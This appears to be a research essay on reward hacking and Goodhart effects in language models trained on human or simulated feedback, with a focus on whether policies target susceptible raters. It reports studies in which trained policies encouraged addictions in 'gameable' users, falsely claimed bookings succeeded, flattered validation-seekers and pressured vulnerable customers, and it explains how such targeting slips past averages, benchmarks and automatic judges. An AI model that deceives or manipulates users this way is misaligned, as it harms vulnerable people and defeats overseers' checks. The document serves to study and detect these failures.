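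Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that there were "clearly further dynamics worth exploring" here. Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) took up some of them and acknowledged that failures involving several agents are less well understood than those involving one. In this later account, the adversary exploits its ability to predict how someone else will optimize. Enron, for example, could legally raise electricity prices by timing the maintenance of its plants, because the market set prices by a known formula. Manheim's general definition of such failures allows for malice but doesn't require it.

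The original category also contains two quite different cases. In one, an agent has a goal of its own, knows how the other party will select, and acts on that knowledge. In the other, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, the other party causes the trouble by offering an incentive. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them. They write the second case as

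agent's new goal = agent's original goal + the regulator's measure

An ordinary feedback-trained policy resembles the second case, with little or nothing in the first term. The policy finds and increases some cause of the measure that used to be constant or unnoticed, such as invented quotations. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as a form of causal Goodhart. So a policy that only adapts to its reward can count as adversarial in their broad sense, even if it has no other aim and no knowledge of its raters.

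*Embedded Agency* describes adversarial Goodhart effects more narrowly, as agents making a measure worse by "intelligently manipulating it." It says a search through a large enough space of options will inevitably find some that carry out adversarial strategies, even if nobody put an adversary there on purpose. But it leaves open whether manipulating the humans who supply a system's goals is extremal, causal or a fifth type.

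### Three meanings of targeting

Asking what the policy does is more useful than asking whether it is an adversary. "Targeting a weakness" can mean at least three things, each requiring more of the policy than the last.

In the weakest sense, a behavior targets a weakness in the raters if it would not have developed without that weakness. Testing this requires training the policy again with better raters. Replacing the raters after training isn't enough, because a habit learned from credulous raters persists when careful ones judge the policy.

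*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this kind with language models as graders. A reference panel agreed with the weaker grader 76 to 82 percent of the time and with the stronger one 92 percent. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end. The weaker grader's rate of incorrect credit started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points, with similar results for policies of three sizes.

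The weakest standard for exploitation requires only that the policy would not have learned the behavior without grading errors. Amplified rater bias always meets this standard. For example, training would not have made prose more confident if nobody overrated confident prose. Even the memorized errors in Yue and Vance's experiments meet it, since the policy would not have learned them from an accurate grader. Showing that a behavior depends on grading errors therefore can't distinguish exploitation from ordinary Goodhart effects.

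On the second reading, the policy's behavior varies with cues about who is judging. The test is to change only the cue in a question and compare the answers. The answers should not differ if all raters share a bias equally, but they should if biases vary between groups, because the covariance identity of Shapira and colleagues applies to each prompt separately. If a prompt indicates that the user likes flattery, optimization can increase flattery for that user and reduce it for others.

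The third and strongest reading requires the model to represent both that its answer is wrong and that this particular rater will miss the error, and to give that answer because of both. Shared bias does not imply this. Manheim notes that an agent's model of its opponents may be explicit or implicit in what it has learned. An implicit model is enough for the second reading, but the third needs something closer to an explicit one. Evidence for the third could come from inside the network, or from how the policy behaves toward a rater whose weakness it has been told about but has never been rewarded for exploiting.

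### Harmful answers for 2 percent of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest demonstration of the second reading. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already had safety training, on the reactions of simulated users. In most settings, another copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They updated the policy with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of matched pairs, then repeated the process with new conversations.

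In the first of four settings, users discussed problems such as gambling or drug use with a therapy chatbot. In the second, they asked an assistant to book tickets, but the booking tool always failed and users couldn't see the error. In the third, they asked whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, they asked about politics. When all users rewarded bad behavior, the policy learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged addictions, falsely reported successful bookings, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. Williams and colleagues found similar results with Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

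A more realistic version of the therapy setting had two types of users. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful wishes, while the rest did not. The policy received notes about each user, and the notes on gameable users suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. In one pair of prompts that differed only in the user's character traits, the policy gave different advice.

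The notes made it easy to tell users apart, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues in a population where half the users were gameable. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users' favorite color was red and the others' was blue. The policy learned the harmful behavior faster from this arbitrary cue than from the notes about gullibility, perhaps because its earlier safety training made it more careful with people described as gullible. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the policy could distinguish users only by how they replied. It still targeted gameable users but often misidentified them, behaving harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with the others.

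### Why averages and benchmarks miss it

Targeting a small group hardly changes average approval. Suppose 2 percent of users are susceptible, and they approve 50 percent of honest answers and 90 percent of harmful ones. If a policy switches to harmful answers for this group alone, the group's approval rises by 40 points, but overall approval rises by only 0.8. Estimating the overall change to within 0.8 points would take about 30,000 judgments of each checkpoint. A few dozen judgments from susceptible users would be enough to detect the change in their group, if the researcher knows who they are.

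Standard safety tests have a similar weakness, because their prompts don't contain the cues that trigger the behavior. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, and scores often stayed the same even for policies trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy policy trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

Some remedies made detection harder. The researchers mixed ordinary safety data into training, up to 75 percent of the total in some runs. In the therapy setting, this improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce harmful replies. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the policy then stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

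Williams and colleagues suggest checking flagged outputs on the kinds of prompts used in training, which usually only the developer can do. This might catch open encouragement of drug use, but their automatic judges had trouble detecting subtler steering, even when the researchers explained what to look for.

### Lowering the standard for everyone

A policy can please a minority of users without targeting them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, asked what a policy does when some users want validation but don't say so. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, varying from 0 to 50 percent the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They evaluated the model on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they are to blame for a conflict. The community had judged half of the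 posters to be at fault. A response counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

The trained policy endorsed everyone more readily. Endorsement of at-fault posters stayed at the base policy's level when there were no validation-seekers and rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for each additional 10 points in their share. Averaged over six runs, the increase was only slightly smaller for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong (11.1 points) than for those who made no request (12.7 points).

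Zhang and colleagues used signal-detection theory to find out whether the policy had become worse at recognizing fault. Let H be the share of blameless posters it endorses, F the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Discrimination (d′) measures how differently the policy treats blameless and at-fault posters, and a lower criterion (c) means that it endorses both more readily. The base policy endorsed 61 percent of blameless posters and 34 percent of at-fault ones. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50 percent lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12, which implies endorsement rates of about 79 and 50 percent.

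When Zhang and colleagues stated the user's goal during training, the same method produced targeting. The policy endorsed at least 96 percent of posters who sought validation, whether or not they were at fault, but endorsed other at-fault posters less often than the base policy did. Whether a policy targets a group can therefore depend on the information it receives as well as on what its users reward.

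A simple calculation helps to explain this. Let q be the probability that a user wants validation, given everything the policy can see. Let a be the reward gained by endorsing such a user and b the reward lost by endorsing someone else. Endorsement pays on average when qa is greater than (1 − q)b, or

q > b / (a + b)

If the two stakes are equal, q must exceed one half. When 2 percent of users are susceptible, that requires a cue more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. A perfectly reliable cue, such as red or blue, meets this requirement. When half of users are susceptible, a slight hint is enough, which may explain why Williams and colleagues' policy made so many mistakes when the opening messages were identical.

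In the main experiment of Zhang and colleagues, about a quarter of the users in the standard mix sought validation, and the opening message predicted a user's goal with a balanced accuracy of only 63 percent. If that accuracy was the same for both groups, the message could move q, the probability that a user sought validation, only between about 16 and 36 percent. Endorsing everyone would then earn the most reward on average if other users penalized it less than about a fifth as much as validation-seekers rewarded it. Zhang and colleagues don't report the sizes of those penalties and rewards, but they found that the policy rarely tried challenging a user during training, so it had little opportunity to learn that other users might prefer a challenge.

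If the policy can't tell raters apart, a bias held by a minority of them can change the answers everyone receives. An increase in the behavior across all types of rater therefore doesn't show that they all rewarded it, which complicates the explanation from shared bias.

The usual tests also did not detect the effect. Scores on a sycophancy benchmark stayed within about 4 points of the base policy's, while endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points. However, all of the training users were simulated, and the people in the study only checked the automatic labels. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the stated goal with an arbitrary tag, training did not produce targeting. This seems to conflict with the favorite-color result, but they ran the tag experiment only once, and training settled into an unusual pattern.

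### Conditional behavior without a strategy

A policy can treat people differently without reasoning about them. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a reward in a given context, and a description of the user is part of the context. The favorite-color experiment shows this because liking red is not a weakness, and the policy only had to learn that one kind of reply earned a reward when red appeared.

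The same thing happens in tasks that involve no persuasion. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) describes models trained with reinforcement learning to predict human ratings of image quality, given a text cue that correlated with the ratings. When the cue was a numerical hint, reversing it at test time cut the rank correlation between the model's predictions and human ratings from 0.88 to about zero. Even the labels A and B, which carry no information about quality, had a small effect. Yue and Vance's policies likewise treated some kinds of question differently without any information about who was judging.

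A policy may even adapt to differences that don't exist among real raters. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared how reward models score the same response when only the description of the user changes. The description accounted for 7 to 30 percent of the variation in scores, but the direction of the effect differed between models. One model gave its highest scores when the user was described as distressed and vulnerable, while another gave its lowest. A policy trained on either could learn to treat distressed people differently because of a quirk in the reward model. Before claiming that a policy exploits a human weakness, a researcher should therefore also check that the people it treats differently are more likely to approve its wrong answers.

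Models can also adapt to vulnerable people without being trained to do so. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 language models a hidden sales goal and had each of them advise simulated customers. They counted a reply as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason to take the promoted option, to decide immediately or to stop asking others. To measure targeting, they compared customers who disclosed a vulnerability with matched customers who stated the opposite:

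targeting = (rate with goal − rate without goal) for vulnerable customers − (rate with goal − rate without goal) for matched customers

The subtraction removes any general increase in pushiness. Across nine open models, the difference was 6.7 points for emotional distress and 10.4 points for financial strain, but −3.4 points for customers who said they knew little about the subject. We would not expect that negative difference from a model that targets the people easiest to fool, although the measure would miss false information quietly given to these customers.

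These models used personal disclosures to serve goals they had just been given, so they weren't repeating a link between a cue and a reward learned in that experiment. They may have drawn on familiar sales talk, in which "money is tight" leads to a pitch about price. But if a model can already use disclosures this way, feedback training may only need to make it do so more often.

### Whether the model knows what it is doing

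Williams and colleagues looked for signs of the third reading by asking a therapy policy, trained with 10 percent gameable users, to reason in a private scratchpad before it replied. They compared its reasoning about two versions of a restaurant owner recovering from methamphetamine addiction, each with different character traits. When the notes about him suggested that he depended on the chatbot, the policy wrote that the drug was necessary for his job and that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back. When the notes described him as willing to examine the effects of his addiction, it wrote that it would warn him about a relapse.

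A policy that fits the third reading would have to represent its advice as bad and the user as unlikely to notice. The scratchpad reasoning, however, nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and only rarely included an openly harmful motive. Many scratchpads also expressed a willingness to manipulate or deceive people for those people's own benefit. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning," because the reasoning came to justify the replies that training had rewarded, even though training had never used the scratchpad.

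When the researchers asked the same policy directly, it said that recommending drug use is never excusable. So it still had the relevant knowledge in some form, but there is no sign that it used it when it gave the advice. The scratchpads are weak evidence either way, because models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect how they reach an answer, and the researchers got detailed explanations only after instructing the policy to keep questioning its own motives.

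The probe that Wen and colleagues used also failed to find a marker of deception, but it tested for only half of what the third reading requires. A fuller test would look for one internal signal that the answer is wrong and another that the rater can't check it, then alter each signal and see whether the answer changes. In a simpler test based only on behavior, researchers could tell the policy that its next rater can run code but can't look up sources, then tell it the reverse about another rater. A policy that has only learned to associate certain cues with reward should not respond consistently to a new description, but if the policy represents what a rater can check, its errors should shift to where that rater won't find them. Researchers would still need to control for ordinary instruction-following, since a helpful model might also offer less code to someone who can't run it.

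### Splitting the gap by type of rater

The approval–correctness gap is an average over raters, so researchers can divide it:

overall gap = sum over types of (share of outputs judged by that type × gap for that type)

The difference that Jiang and colleagues use can then be calculated for the false positive rate. Suppose susceptible raters and other raters both accept 40 percent of wrong answers from the base policy. After training, susceptible raters accept 75 percent of the wrong answers written for them, and the others accept 50 percent of those written for them. The false positive rate has risen by 35 points among susceptible raters and 10 points among the others, a difference of 25 points.

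The same answers may fool one group more than the other, so this difference alone is not evidence of targeting. To test for targeting, researchers can have the less susceptible raters also judge the answers written for the susceptible group. If they still accept 50 percent, the policy may be treating both groups alike. If the figure is clearly different, the answers have changed with the cue. Both groups must get the same questions, and researchers should classify raters beforehand using separate material. Otherwise, people who approved several wrong answers by chance would look like a susceptible group.

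The policy in the study by Wen and colleagues received no information about who would judge it, so the second reading could not apply to individual raters. Paid annotation usually works this way. Williams and colleagues point out that a policy trained on annotators' judgments can generally learn to exploit only weaknesses that raise its average reward across the whole group, which is close to the shared-bias explanation. An exception arises when annotators chat with the model themselves, because their messages can reveal something about them.

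Training on user feedback from a product gives a policy many more cues about the person judging it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the reward model took up to ten turns of conversation as input and predicted whether the user would react with a heart. Users reacted this way to about 0.1 percent of messages, often in conversations about bonding with the AI or about personal writing, so a small and unusual part of the population supplied the positive examples. Targeting could develop in this setting, but Meta's researchers did not test whether the trained model treated susceptible users differently.

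Evidence from real people is still indirect. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and others in which people took advice from a GPT-4o model with a hidden objective. The odds that they chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they rated the adviser as helpful. The objective came from a prompt, so the experiment can't show that feedback training produces such behavior. Williams and colleagues consider a direct test costly and, in settings like therapy, possibly unethical, because it would mean repeatedly deploying a policy that might learn to harm the people rating it. Reading comprehension would be a safer place to start. Researchers could tell the policy whether each rater has the passage, train it on those raters' verdicts, and check whether it invents more quotations for raters who don't have the passage.
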